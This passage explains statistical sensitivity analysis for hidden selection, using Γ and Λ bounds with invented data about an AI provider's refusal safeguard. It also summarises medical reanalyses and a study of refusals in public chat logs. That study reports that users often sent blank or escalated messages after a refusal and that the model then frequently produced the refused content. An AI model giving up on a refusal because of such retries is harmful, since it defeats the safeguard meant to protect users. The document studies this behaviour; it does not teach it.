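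The dispute over whether to test for no effect on anyone or no effect on average goes back to Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman in 1935. Fogarty (2016), in *Studentized sensitivity analysis for the sample average treatment effect*, explains that the distinction matters more when people choose their own treatment, because they may choose it expecting to benefit. A user who knows she acts on impulse might turn on a refusal policy, while someone whom refusals would only annoy leaves it off. Critics feared that a sensitivity analysis assuming the same effect for everyone would then exaggerate how much hidden selection a result can withstand.

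Fogarty's test allows effects to vary. For each pair, it takes the difference in outcomes, d, and subtracts the most that hidden selection could have contributed:

d − (Γ − 1)/(Γ + 1) × |d|

It then divides the average of these corrected differences by its standard error. In the invented data at day 90, d is +1 in the 792 pairs where only the non-adopter had an incident, −1 in the 392 pairs where only the adopter did, and 0 in the rest. The test no longer rejects the hypothesis of no average effect once Γ reaches about 1.83, almost the same value as before.

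That agreement is typical. Fogarty proves the critics right that the older test, when used for average effects, can reject too often even in very large samples. But the problem seems small in practice, because the test gets the worst-case average right and can only understate the spread around it, so its breakdown value is rarely far off.

#### Counting the incidents prevented

Wilson (2026), in *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes*, goes further and bounds the size of the effect. The method starts with the number of incidents the safeguard prevented among adopters minus the number it caused. Many patterns of individual effects could produce the same net number, and an analyst can reject that number only by rejecting all of them. Wilson proves that one pattern is always the hardest to reject, so a single calculation is enough.

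In the invented data, the matched non-adopters had 800 incidents. At Γ = 1.5, the adopters would have had between 800/1.5 = 533 and 800 × 1.5 = 1,200 without the safeguard. They had 400 with it, so the safeguard prevented between 133 and 800 of their incidents, an effect on adopters of +0.003 to +0.020. Allowing for sampling error at the 5% level reduces the lower bound from 133 to about 85 incidents.

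By the same reasoning, the matched non-adopters would have had between 267 and 600 incidents with the safeguard. Averaged over all 80,000 users in the pairs, the survival difference at day 90 is between about +0.004 and +0.017, before accounting for sampling error. The bounds in the previous section assume that the safeguard never causes an incident. This range instead requires a defensible limit on Γ.

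Dropping the no-harm assumption can weaken the evidence considerably when outcomes are common. In one of Wilson's examples, with 1,000 pairs, only the treated person succeeded in 70 pairs and only the untreated person in 30. The p-value for no net benefit is about 0.00004 with the assumption and about 0.01 without it. For the invented provider, dropping the assumption barely weakens the evidence, because few pairs contain an incident that could fit some other pattern. The breakdown value for no net effect on adopters is 1.81.

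These ranges leave out the 20,000 unmatched non-adopters and apply to one date. They also depend on Γ, which compares two matched users' odds of adopting, whereas Λ in the marginal sensitivity model compares a user's true odds with the odds estimated from recorded data.

### Testing each date separately

A test based on which user has the first incident combines early and late effects. If users learn to get around a refusal policy after a month, the provider would want to know whether the benefit was limited to the first 30 days. Lee and Lee (2024), in *A Randomization-Based Method for Evaluating Time-Varying Treatment Effects*, separately test for each date the hypothesis that the treatment had no effect on anyone up to that time.

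Each user gets a score for each date, called a pseudo-observation. With n users in the matched sample, the score is

n × (survival estimate from everyone) − (n − 1) × (survival estimate without this user)

If nobody's record ends early, the score is 1 for a user still free of incidents and 0 for anyone else. When some records do end early, the score can take other values, and the provider can still compute it for every user. The test adds up the adopter-minus-non-adopter differences, d. If there is no effect, hidden selection can push the total up to an average of

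(Γ − 1)/(Γ + 1) × the sum of |d|

with a variance of 4Γ/(1 + Γ)² times the sum of d². Comparing the observed total with these figures gives the largest p-value, as before. In the invented data, the breakdown value is about 1.7 at day 30 and 1.8 at day 90. The adopters' advantage is proportionally the same on both days, but fewer people have had an incident by day 30.

Lee and Lee also combine the dates into one overall test, which takes the largest standardised total and corrects for having looked at several. They compared it with the paired Prentice–Wilcoxon test, a standard test for paired survival data, in simulations with 500 pairs and no hidden selection. When the treatment helped early and harmed later, the new test detected an effect in 79% of runs and the standard test in 38%. When the benefit appeared only late, the figures were 93% and 61%. The two tests performed about equally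 well when the benefit was steady or faded.

Lee and Lee applied the method to the Korean Longitudinal Study of Aging, which has followed people who were 45 or older in 2006, to test whether an active social life prolongs survival. Here too the participants chose the "treatment", and healthier people find it easier to go out. Before matching, 34% of socially disengaged people reported bad health, compared with 18% of highly engaged people. They formed 1,474 matched pairs, in which the figures were 19% and 18%, and used deaths up to 2022.

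| Years of follow-up | Largest Γ tested that still gave p below 0.05 | After correcting for several dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10, 12 and 14 | 1 | 1 |

The overall test remained significant up to Γ = 1.2, and the Prentice–Wilcoxon test up to 1.1. Lee and Lee conclude that social engagement prolonged survival throughout the follow-up, with an effect that weakened over time. Their conclusion seems too strong for the later years. From year 10 onwards, a hidden factor that changed the odds of being socially active by 10% could explain the results, and unrecorded differences in health could easily change the odds by that much. Rejecting "no effect up to year 14" doesn't show that an effect lasted for 14 years, since that hypothesis would be false even if engagement had only postponed some deaths in year 3.

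The analysis shows how a provider could report a safeguard whose effect fades. Reporting only a single breakdown value of 1.2 would have hidden the difference between the first eight years and the later years.

### When the matches are not exact

We have assumed so far that every adopter has a perfect match, which is unlikely. In the earlier account-age example, 30,000 adopters and only 20,000 non-adopters have old accounts, so if each non-adopter is matched only once, 10,000 of these adopters have no partner with an old account.

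If the provider pairs them with new accounts anyway, it introduces a bias it could have observed. Old accounts had a 60% chance of adopting and new ones 20%, so their odds of adopting differ by a factor of 6 even without any hidden trait. A Γ of 1.82 would be far too small for those pairs.

The provider could instead drop the 10,000 adopters and keep 30,000 exact pairs. The non-adopter would then have the first incident in about 522 of the 839 pairs with a visible order, and the breakdown value would fall to 1.46. Part of the original advantage came from account age. The smaller sample also has fewer old accounts, so its result applies to a different group of users. The provider could also let several adopters share one non-adopter, which keeps everyone but requires a more complicated calculation.

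Matching on dozens of recorded traits unavoidably leaves some mismatch, so Γ has to cover both the remaining recorded differences and the hidden ones. *Testing Biased Randomization Assumptions and Quantifying Imperfect Matching and Residual Confounding* (2021) addresses the risk that the remaining recorded differences alone exceed the assumed Γ. Heng, Shen and Wang (2023) describe the usual remedy in *Reconciling Overt Bias and Hidden Bias in Sensitivity Analysis*. The analyst first tests whether the recorded traits are consistent with Γ = 1. If they aren't, the analyst raises Γ until they are and starts the sensitivity analysis from that value.

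Heng and colleagues also identify an error in the opposite direction. The standard calculation assigns each matched group the bias that would most weaken the result, without checking whether that bias fits the recorded traits. Some of these worst cases would have produced a much larger imbalance in, say, account age than the matched data contain. Their method discards cases inconsistent with the recorded imbalance and finds the largest p-value among the rest. The balance check uses part of the 5% error allowance.

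They tried it on 1,819 American students, comparing total years of education between those who attended a two-year community college and those who attended a four-year college. After matching on 20 traits, the standard analysis had a breakdown value of 3.47, and theirs had 4.22. Their method needs no extra assumptions beyond some technical conditions, so a provider with imperfect matches has good reason to use it.

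Another difficulty is that the matching algorithm's choice of pairs depends on who adopted the safeguard. *Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies with Flexible Matched Designs* (2024) finds that Rosenbaum's analysis remains justified under flexible matching, but with a modified interpretation.

Some safeguards have several settings, such as a refusal policy with five levels of strictness. Heng and Kang show that labelling the stricter user in each pair the adopter can give misleading results, because two users one level apart shouldn't have the same limit on their odds as two users four levels apart. They generalise Γ to account for the size of the gap.

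### Refusals in public chat logs

Kireyev applied Γ in the study mentioned earlier, which examined near-identical prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. In one set of logs, ten conversations opened with the same request for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and complied once. Chance partly determines which users are refused, so hidden selection should be weaker here than when users choose whether to have a safeguard.

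The data were 354,127 English-language conversations with 15 models, all released in 2025 or earlier, from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Kireyev analysed each model separately within each pool of conversations, which gave 19 cells, 13 of them with enough data for a precise estimate. The analysis covered only prompts that a moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky. A language model classified the first response as a refusal or not, and the outcome was whether the user then sent another message. To compare similar prompts, Kireyev adjusted for the risk rating and for an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the prompt's content.

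In seven of the 13 cells, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The reduction was largest for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, at 17.4 points, and fell to 13.4 and 9.8 points for two later versions. Refusals had no clear effect in the other six cells. Adjustment changed the estimates substantially for some models. For Koala-13b, it shrank a raw gap of 21 points to 3, because risky prompts drew more refusals and came from users who were more likely to leave anyway.

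In the GPT-3.5-turbo cell, refusals instead appeared to increase re-engagement by 8.2 points. Kireyev traced this to persistent users. Of all messages sent after a refusal, 41% were blank, which made the model respond again and often produce the content it had just refused. Of the non-empty messages, 78% retried or escalated the request. Treating every conversation as independent would have made the increase look significant, but allowing for repeated users increased the margin of error more than sixfold, and the range then included zero. Comparing only conversations from different users cut the estimate to 1.9 points.

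#### How much the Γ values add

Kireyev reports that in six of the 13 cells, a hidden variable would have to change the odds of a refusal by more than a factor of 3 to overturn the matched comparison. Three of those six results are less reassuring than they sound because they come from matching on the risk rating alone, which can pair prompts that have nothing else in common. One pair matched a request for code to destroy the world with a medical exam question about a facial nerve.

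For GPT-4o-mini on general traffic, this crude matching gave a loss of 13.1 points and a Γ of 4.9. Kireyev's main estimate for the same cell was a loss of 1.0 point, which isn't distinguishable from zero. The main estimate for Koala-13b, another of the three cells matched this way, isn't distinguishable from zero either. In these three cells, a high Γ reflects a large gap in a badly matched comparison, and much of that gap comes from recorded differences between the prompts. The other three cells were also matched on content, so their Γ values of 3.2 to 6.3 are better evidence.

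Kireyev acknowledges that the adjustment could miss a feature of the writing, or a sign of an attempted jailbreak, that affects both the model's answer and the user's next step. Kireyev also notes that both collections come from research-oriented sites whose users include many enthusiasts and testers, so the sizes of the losses may not apply to consumer products, and that the LMSYS data have no user identifiers. The labels are imperfect because the two judging models disagreed on 11% of first responses, but the largest effects remained after everything was relabelled with the second judge.

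For a provider interested in safety, the main limit is still that the outcome is re-engagement, not incidents. Kireyev's study doesn't bound the time to a user's first incident, and neither does the earlier research it reviews, which covers users' opinions of refusals and their votes between competing answers. Re-engagement isn't a good substitute because its meaning for safety is unclear. Across the 13 cells, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal renewed or escalated the request, so a user who stays may be at greater risk than one who leaves. A user who leaves may have calmed down or may have taken the same request to another chatbot.

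## Bounding the whole survival curve with the marginal sensitivity model

Rosenbaum's Γ works best with matched pairs and a test of whether the safeguard had any effect. A provider that wants bounds on the survival difference for all 100,000 users, on any day it chooses, can use the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. The model uses one parameter, Λ, to limit how strong hidden selection is assumed to be, and it doesn't require matched pairs or proportional hazards.

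### What Λ limits

The provider can estimate each user's odds of having the safeguard from recorded data. In the invented data, before it uses any recorded traits, the estimate for everyone is 40,000 to 60,000, or 2/3. A user's true odds may be higher or lower because of things the provider did not record. Λ is the largest factor by which the true and estimated odds may differ:

1/Λ ≤ true odds / estimated odds ≤ Λ

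At Λ = 1 there is no hidden selection. A user with an estimated 40% chance of adopting has estimated odds of 2/3. At Λ = 2, the true odds lie between 1/3 and 4/3, so the user's true chance could be anywhere from 25% to 57%. If the provider uses recorded traits, the limit applies among users who share them. For example, 60% of old accounts adopted the safeguard, so Λ = 2 allows true chances from 43% to 75% for those accounts.

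The provider doesn't have to say what the hidden factors are or how many there are. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) calls the model nonparametric because it assumes nothing about how a user's odds depend on those factors.

### From odds to a range of effects

Let r be the adopters' 90-day risk with the safeguard, which is 0.01, and let v be the unobserved risk that non-adopters would have had with it. Of all users, a fraction 0.4r are adopters who would have an incident by day 90 with the safeguard, and a fraction 0.6v are non-adopters who would. The odds of adopting within this combined group are therefore (0.4r)/(0.6v). The estimated odds are 0.4/0.6, so the ratio of the two is r/v, which the marginal sensitivity model requires to lie between 1/Λ and Λ.

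The same argument, applied to users who would stay free of incidents with the safeguard, puts (1 − r)/(1 − v) between the same limits. When r is small, the two conditions together give

r/Λ ≤ v ≤ the smaller of Λr and 1 − (1 − r)/Λ

*Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding* (Dorn, Guo and Kallus, 2021) gives this formula for any yes-or-no outcome. When the risk r is 1%, Λr is the smaller of the two upper limits until Λ reaches 99. So at Λ = 2, non-adopters would have had a risk between 0.5% and 2.0% with the safeguard. By the same reasoning, adopters would have had a risk between 1.0% and 4.0% without it.

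The incidents in the logs and these two unseen risks determine the survival difference:

0.008 + 0.4 × (adopters' risk without the safeguard) − 0.6 × (non-adopters' risk with it)

| Λ | Non-adopters' risk with the safeguard | Adopters' risk without it | Survival difference at day 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | +0.010 |
| 1.5 | 0.67% to 1.5% | 1.33% to 3.0% | +0.0043 to +0.016 |
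| 2 | 0.5% to 2.0% | 1.0% to 4.0% | 0 to +0.021 |
| 3 | 0.33% to 3.0% | 0.67% to 6.0% | −0.0073 to +0.030 |
| 10 | 0.1% to 10% | 0.2% to 20% | −0.051 to +0.087 |
| 100 | 0.01% to 99% | 0.02% to 99% | −0.586 to +0.404 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | −0.592 to +0.408 |

The breakdown value is 2, because at Λ = 2 the logs become consistent with a safeguard that does nothing. If the safeguard does nothing, 1,600 users would have had an incident with or without it, and 400 of them adopted it. Their odds of adopting were 400 to 1,200, or 1/3, which is half the estimated odds. When incidents are this rare and the provider uses no recorded traits, the breakdown value is the non-adopters' risk divided by the adopters' risk, whatever share of users adopted.

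The three safeguards that could all have produced the same logs require different amounts of hidden selection. Λ must be at least 1.5 for the safeguard that cuts every user's risk by two thirds, at least 2 for the one that has no effect, and at least 4 for the one that doubles the risk. A provider that could justify a limit on Λ below 1.5 would rule out all three.

As with Γ, these are minimum values. A trait that predicts incidents only loosely has to be more strongly related to adoption. In the earlier example of a useless safeguard, high-risk users' odds of adopting were 4,000 to 18,000, which is a third of the estimated odds, so Λ for that trait was 3.

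The lower bound on the survival difference combines the highest possible risk for non-adopters with the lowest possible risk for adopters. Dorn and Guo prove that both extremes can occur together under the same hidden selection, so the bounds on the difference are sharp. They call this surprising because it isn't expected to hold in general for Rosenbaum's model, where other researchers needed an extra symmetry assumption to get the same result.

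At Λ = 1.5, the range is close to the +0.004 to +0.017 that Wilson's method gave at Γ = 1.5. Wilson's range covered only the 80,000 users in matched pairs, while this one covers all users.

#### Adding account age

Recorded traits affect these bounds, although they made no difference to Manski's worst-case bounds. Using the earlier split by account age, the provider applies Λ separately to old and new accounts and averages the results. At Λ = 1.5, the range becomes +0.0005 to +0.013, and the breakdown value falls from 2 to about 1.55.

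Part of the raw difference came from account age, and the provider has now removed that part. Λ now has to account only for selection that account age doesn't explain. If age was the main reason for adopting, a breakdown value of 1.55 after adjusting for it could be more reassuring than a value of 2 before.

Dorn and Guo show that recorded traits can also narrow the range. In a model they work through, better prediction of the outcome leaves less for hidden factors to affect, and perfect prediction would give a single value for the effect however large Λ was. This benefit is largely lost when incidents are rare. By the formula above, a trait can narrow the range in this way only if it picks out users with a risk above 1/(1 + Λ), which is one in three at Λ = 2, and few providers could identify such a group.

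### Why the bounds stay useful for rare incidents

As Λ grows without limit, the unseen risks can take any value from 0% to 100%, and the range widens to Manski's −0.592 to +0.408. But it widens slowly. At Λ = 10, a user with an estimated 40% chance of adopting could have had a true chance as low as 6% or as high as 87%, yet the range is only 0.14 wide.

This is because Λ multiplies an observed risk, and the observed risks are small. For Λ up to 49, the width of the range in the invented data is

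0.014 × (Λ − 1/Λ)

If incidents were ten times rarer in both groups, the range would be ten times narrower, but the breakdown value would still be 2 and Manski's range would still have a width of 1. A cap on the unseen risk also gives a narrow range, but the provider has to choose the cap directly, whereas Λ ties the limit to the incident rates in the logs.

The method needs users both with and without the safeguard for every combination of recorded traits. If a rule gives the safeguard to every flagged account, the provider has to use the worst-case bounds or a cap for those accounts.

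Masten and colleagues limit hidden selection similarly, but use probabilities instead of odds. Their parameter, c, is the most by which a user's true probability of adopting can differ from the estimated one. The breakdown value in the invented data would be 0.15, because the safeguard could be useless only if incident-prone users had a 25% chance of adopting instead of the estimated 40%. Their bounds reach Manski's at a finite value, c = 0.6 here. Probabilities are easier to explain, but a fixed c is awkward when adoption is rare. If only 5% of users adopt, c = 0.05 already allows some users to have had no chance of adopting.

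### How Λ relates to Γ

Γ limits how much the odds of adopting the safeguard can differ between two users with the same recorded traits, while Λ limits how far any user's odds can be from the odds estimated for users with those traits. The estimated probability is the average of those users' true probabilities, so the estimated odds lie between their lowest and highest true odds. If Γ is 2, the highest is at most twice the lowest, so every user's odds are within a factor of 2 of the estimate and Λ is at most 2.

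The reverse doesn't hold, because if Λ is 2, one user's odds could be twice the estimate and another's half of it, a factor of 4 apart. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, prove in general that a limit of Γ implies that Λ is no larger than Γ, while a given Λ allows a Γ of up to Λ squared.

So Λ = 2 is a weaker assumption than Γ = 2, and its bounds also hold under Γ = 2. The gap between the two parameters depends on the hidden factor. If half of all users had a 25% chance of adopting and the other half a 55% chance, the average would be 40%, Λ would be 2 and Γ would be about 3.7. But if the only hidden difference is between the few users who will have an incident and the many who won't, the estimated odds of adopting almost equal the odds for users who won't have one, so Λ and Γ are nearly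 equal. In that case, explaining the invented data with a useless safeguard requires Λ = 2 and Γ = 2.02. This is why the matched-pair test approached nearly the same breakdown value as the number of pairs grew.

Papers often use the same letter for both parameters, so a reader who sees "Γ = 1.5" needs to check which comparison it refers to.

### How the bounds became sharp

Tan noticed that linear programming could find the highest and lowest estimates for a given Λ. Zhao and colleagues point out that Tan did not allow for sampling variation in those limits, so the method was of little practical use. They added confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the data, and Dorn and Guo credit them with much of the model's later popularity.

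Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem of hidden selection with beta carotene. A 1990 review concluded that the available data strongly supported the idea that dietary carotenoids reduce the risk of lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene than among those who didn't. People who take vitamin supplements tend to be healthier and better off already, much as people who switch on a safeguard may be more cautious.

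The method starts from inverse probability weighting. Each adopter in the invented data had an estimated 40% chance of adopting, so each counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5 users. Hidden selection makes the correct weights uncertain, and at Λ = 2 each could be anywhere from 1.75 to 4. To find the highest possible risk with the safeguard, the method gives a weight of 4 to the 400 adopters who had an incident and 1.75 to the other 39,600.

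Those weights add up to only 70,900 users, although the adopters are supposed to represent all 100,000. The resulting risk is 1,600 in 70,900, or 2.3%, whereas the highest possible risk would be 1.6% if the weights had to add up to 100,000. The non-adopters' weights have the same problem, and the errors combine. With this method, the breakdown value in the invented data would be about 1.42 instead of 2, so the provider would conclude that its result was much more fragile than it is.

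Dorn and Guo showed that the older bounds are almost always too wide, even with unlimited data, because they only require the weights to add up correctly. The reweighted adopters must also match all users on every recorded trait and combination of traits. For example, if half of all accounts are old, half of the reweighted adopters must have old accounts. Tan had identified these requirements in 2006 but thought it impractical to impose them all. Dorn and Guo proved that it is enough to impose one, which is that the reweighted adopters match all users on a particular quantile of the outcome, predicted from recorded traits. If the provider predicts this quantile badly, the bounds become too wide but still contain the true effect, provided the other estimates are sound.

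Their guarantees for estimates from real samples covered only continuous outcomes, such as blood pressure. Dorn, Guo and Kallus extended them to yes-or-no outcomes, which include whether a user has had an incident by day 90.

### From one day to the whole curve

If every record is complete, a provider can bound the whole survival curve by repeating the calculation for each day. By day 30, 133 adopters and 400 non-adopters have had an incident. At Λ = 1.5, the survival difference on that day is between +0.0015 and +0.0053. The provider doesn't need a new assumption for each date, because the limit on the odds of adopting applies whenever the incident happens.

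If incidents occur at a steady rate, adding up the daily bounds gives an average of 0.20 to 0.72 extra incident-free days per user over 90 days. With no limit on hidden selection, the range is −53.6 to +36.4 days.

The method does not assume that the safeguard's effect is constant over time. Suppose users learn to get around a refusal policy after a month, and the adopters have 100 incidents by day 30 and 600 by day 90. If the non-adopters' figures stay the same, the breakdown value is about 2.7 on day 30 and 1.3 on day 90.

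#### When some records end early

*Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (Baitairian, Sebastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to data in which some records end before an incident, as is usual in real logs. It uses Γ for Λ.

The first step replaces each user's outcome with a censoring-weighted one. A user with no logged incident by day t counts as 0. A user with a logged incident by day t counts as 1 divided by the probability that a similar user's record would still be open at the time of the incident. If 80% of similar users still have open records on day 30, an incident on day 30 counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 incidents. The extra 0.25 accounts for incidents that were missed because the record had already ended. The average weighted outcome among similar users estimates their risk of an incident by day t.

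We use the quantile to find the worst case for hidden selection. At Λ = 2, the highest possible risk for non-adopters comes from doubling the weight of the top third of adopters' outcomes and halving the weight of the rest. In general, the top group is a share 1/(1 + Λ) of the users with given traits, which keeps the total weight at 1. The quantile is the cut-off between the two groups. If fewer than a third of those users have an incident, the cut-off is zero and every incident counts double, which is the Λr in the earlier formula. The lowest possible risk comes from doubling the weight of the bottom third instead.

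A regression then predicts this worst-case outcome for each non-adopter from recorded traits. The method averages the adopters' outcomes with the non-adopters' predicted ones, then adds a correction based on the prediction errors for adopters, weighted by the estimated odds of not adopting. The correction averages zero when the predictions are right, and it cancels their error when they are wrong but the estimated odds are right. The same steps with the groups reversed give bounds on survival without the safeguard. The lower bound on the survival difference is the lowest curve with the safeguard minus the highest curve without it.

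The two terms in the title describe what happens when parts of this go wrong:

- "Doubly sharp" means that if the quantile is right, the bounds approach the narrowest possible ones in large samples as long as either the odds of adopting or the outcome regression is right.
- "Doubly valid" means that if the quantile is wrong, the bounds may be too wide but still contain the true effect in large samples, again as long as one of the other two is right. The regression then has to be right for the outcome built from the wrong quantile.

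Both properties depend on the chosen Λ being large enough and on a correct model for when records end. Baitairian and colleagues acknowledge that nothing else in the method makes up for an error in that model. The properties also depend on hidden factors not affecting when a record ends, an assumption that would fail if users who are about to have an incident close their accounts first.

For a provider with rare incidents, estimating the quantile is the smallest of these problems. In the invented data, the quantile is zero for any Λ below 49, so there is hardly anything to estimate.

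### Tests on simulated data

Seungjae Lee, Ji Hoon Park and Woojoo Lee introduced the main earlier method for this problem in 2024. As Baitairian and colleagues describe it, the method adapts the bounds of Zhao and colleagues to restricted mean survival time. It reweights a Kaplan–Meier curve, the standard estimate of survival when some records end early, and searches numerically for the weights that give the highest and lowest results. It assumes that the time at which a record ends is unrelated to treatment or to any recorded or hidden trait.

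Baitairian and colleagues adapted the older method to the survival difference and compared it with the new one on 20 simulated data sets of 1,000 people each, with two recorded traits, two hidden traits and a true Λ of 3. When the analysis also used Λ = 3, the bounds from both methods almost always contained the true difference, and the new bounds were typically inside the older ones. The new method took 1 minute and 48 seconds on a computer with 32 processors, while the older one took 12 hours and 48 minutes.

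For restricted mean survival time in the same simulation, the new method was only slightly faster, taking 8 hours and 48 minutes compared with 9 hours and 54 minutes for the old one. In a small set of breast cancer data, it was at least 20 times slower for that measure. Lee, Park and Lee also offer a faster approximation, which Baitairian and colleagues left out because it needs further assumptions about censoring.

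When the end of a record depended on treatment and recorded traits, the new bounds were wider than the old ones at late times. Baitairian and colleagues also tried weighting the people who are still under observation and event-free at time t, instead of those with an event. This version became unstable at late times, when few records remain open, and they recommend the version based on events.

The simulation's conditions were also fairly favorable to the method. Event times came from a proportional hazards model, which the bounds don't require, so the simulation didn't test how well the estimates work when hazards aren't proportional. Censoring times followed a pattern that the Cox model for censoring could fit correctly. Estimation is likely to be harder for a provider whose users leave in bursts, for example after a price rise or a bad update.

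### Two medical reanalyses

Baitairian and colleagues then reanalysed data on 5,735 critically ill patients in five American hospitals. Within a day of entering intensive care, some had a right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a tube into the heart to take measurements. These patients had lower survival even after adjustment for 47 recorded traits. Dorn, Guo and Kallus had estimated the difference in 30-day survival at 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 7.8).

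Doctors choose sicker patients for the procedure, so hidden selection is an obvious alternative explanation, and even weak selection could be enough. At day 30, the breakdown value was about 1.2 with the new survival bounds and 1.15 with the older ones. Dorn, Guo and Kallus had found similar values, 1.23 and 1.17, by treating 30-day survival as a yes-or-no outcome. Allowing for sampling error reduced their 1.23 to 1.12.

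To judge how large 1.2 is, Baitairian and colleagues left out each recorded trait in turn and noted the largest factor by which any patient's estimated odds of having the procedure changed. These benchmarks ranged from 1.07, for a weakened immune system, to 35.6, for a measure of oxygen in the blood, with a median of 1.63. Only nine were below 1.2. A hidden trait that mattered as much as a typical recorded one could therefore explain the whole difference, so Baitairian and colleagues decline to conclude that the procedure does harm. Each benchmark reflects only the most affected patient, so it can exaggerate a trait's usual importance, which makes Λ harder to choose.

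The other data set covers 686 German breast cancer patients. All had chemotherapy, and some also took tamoxifen, a drug that blocks the effect of oestrogen on tumours. The outcome was time until the cancer returned, a new tumour appeared or the patient died. Tamoxifen appeared to help. At five years, the breakdown value was 1.47 with the new bounds and 1.35 with the older ones.

Sharper bounds made little difference in a sample this small, as the breakdown values fell to 1.09 and 1.08 with 95% confidence intervals. The choice of benchmark mattered more. An expert consulted for the 2024 study expected hidden selection to be weaker than selection by tumour size. That study put the benchmark for tumour size at 1.17, while Baitairian and colleagues put it at 2.05 because they estimated each patient's odds from a model fitted to other patients. Before allowing for sampling error, a benchmark of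 1.17 would support a benefit from tamoxifen, but 2.05 would not.

Randomised trials have found that adding tamoxifen to chemotherapy helps. The low breakdown value therefore reflected weak data, and a low value is likewise not evidence that a provider's safeguard is useless.

### Assumptions of the bounds and models for estimating them

The bounds don't assume a particular shape for the survival curves or a constant treatment effect, but computing them requires estimating several quantities, usually with models. Baitairian and colleagues used logistic regression for the odds of treatment, linear quantile regression for the cut-off, random forests for the worst-case outcome, and a Cox proportional hazards model for the chance that a record is still open.

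So their analysis assumes proportional hazards for when records end, but not for when patients die. Replacing the Cox model with a more flexible one wouldn't change how the bounds are defined. In the invented data, every record runs to day 90, so the provider wouldn't need a censoring model.

Masten and colleagues make the same distinction. They derive their bounds without parametric assumptions, then estimate them with flexible parametric models. They point out that the data can be used to test those models, which isn't true of a limit on hidden selection.

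Λ must also cover errors in the adoption model, which leaves less room for hidden selection. In a simulation, Zhao and colleagues deliberately left a term out of their model for who had an observed outcome. The model's odds were wrong by a factor of up to about 1.9, but a Λ of 1.1 to 1.2 was enough for the bounds to contain the true average. Small errors in the adoption model may therefore matter less than the largest of them suggests.

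*Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effect to Unmeasured Confounding in Observational Studies* (Huang, Xu and Dulai, 2019), by contrast, builds proportional hazards into its model of the outcome. It compares two types of drug for inflammatory bowel disease by the time to remission. The choice of drug depends partly on patients' and doctors' preferences, which no database records fully. The method therefore assumes a hidden yes-or-no trait that half of all patients have and that is unrelated to their recorded traits. One sensitivity parameter sets how strongly the hidden trait affects the choice of drug, through a probit model, which turns a weighted sum of traits into a probability. A second sets how much the hidden trait multiplies the rate of remission, through a Cox model.

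The algorithm estimates how likely each patient is to have the trait, given the drug they took and when they recovered, then refits the models and repeats. It produces a single estimate of the drug's effect for each pair of strengths. This has some advantages over Λ, because an analyst can give the hidden trait a moderate effect on the outcome instead of assuming the worst, and the method can handle competing events, such as surgery that prevents remission from being observed. But its estimates depend on the assumption that the drug and the hidden trait each multiply the rate of remission by a factor that stays constant over time.

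A simulated analysis can target a measure other than a hazard ratio. In *Flexible quantitative bias analysis for unmeasured confounding in subject-level indirect treatment comparisons*, Soutar, Macdougall and colleagues (2025) propose a method for the difference in restricted mean survival time, and note that few methods of this kind remain valid when proportional hazards fails. A provider with a specific hidden trait in mind could use such a method alongside Λ.

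## Judging how strong the hidden selection could be

In the invented data, a useless safeguard could look effective if Λ were 2. That is reassuring only if selection that strong is implausible among the provider's users, which we can't tell from the logs alone.

One approach is to look for a plausible factor strong enough to explain the difference in risk. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered whether some unknown trait made people both smoke and get lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and no plausible candidate was known. In our invented example, non-adopters have only twice the adopters' risk, so a trait that explained the difference would need to be only twice as common among non-adopters. Impulsiveness, for example, might be that much more common among them.

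*Calibrating confounding strength in sensitivity models for weighting estimators* (Baitairian, Sebastien and colleagues, 2025) cites Cornfield's argument as a model for how to question experts. Because experts can be biased or have no opinion, the paper also reviews ways to get evidence from data.

### Dropping a recorded trait

Benchmarking treats a recorded trait as if it were hidden. A provider estimates each user's odds of adopting the safeguard with and without the trait. The trait's benchmark is the largest factor, up or down, by which leaving it out changes any user's estimated odds. The provider could do this for past flags, account age, moderation scores and hours of use, all measured before time zero.

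In the earlier split by account age, the estimated odds are 1.5 for old accounts and 1/4 for new ones. Without account age, they are 2/3 for everyone. Including account age changes the odds by a factor of 2.25 for old accounts and 2.67 for new ones, and the benchmark is the larger factor, 2.67. The breakdown value after adjusting for account age was about 1.55, so a hidden factor that shifted the odds as much as account age does could, in the worst case, explain all of the remaining difference.

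Baitairian and colleagues recommend dropping groups of traits as well as single ones, because several hidden factors may act together. Dropping groups also helps when traits overlap. If account age and total hours of use contain much the same information, dropping either one barely changes the odds, so both look unimportant. Baitairian and colleagues also recommend reporting every benchmark, though analysts tend to report only the highest.

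### Why benchmarks can mislead

The highest benchmark can depend on very few people. Suppose 50 of 100,000 users each had three earlier flags, and 40 of those 50 adopted the safeguard. Their odds of adopting are 4, which is six times the estimate that ignores flags, so the benchmark is 6. If five more of them had adopted, their odds would be 9 and the benchmark would more than double, to 13.5.

A factor can strongly predict adoption without predicting incidents. Account age has a benchmark of 2.67, yet adjusting for it reduced the estimated survival difference only from +0.010 to +0.0068. A hidden factor with the same benchmark could remove the rest only if it predicted incidents much better than account age does. Rosenbaum and Silber's method makes this requirement explicit by splitting Γ into two strengths, one for how well the factor predicts adoption and one for how well it predicts incidents.

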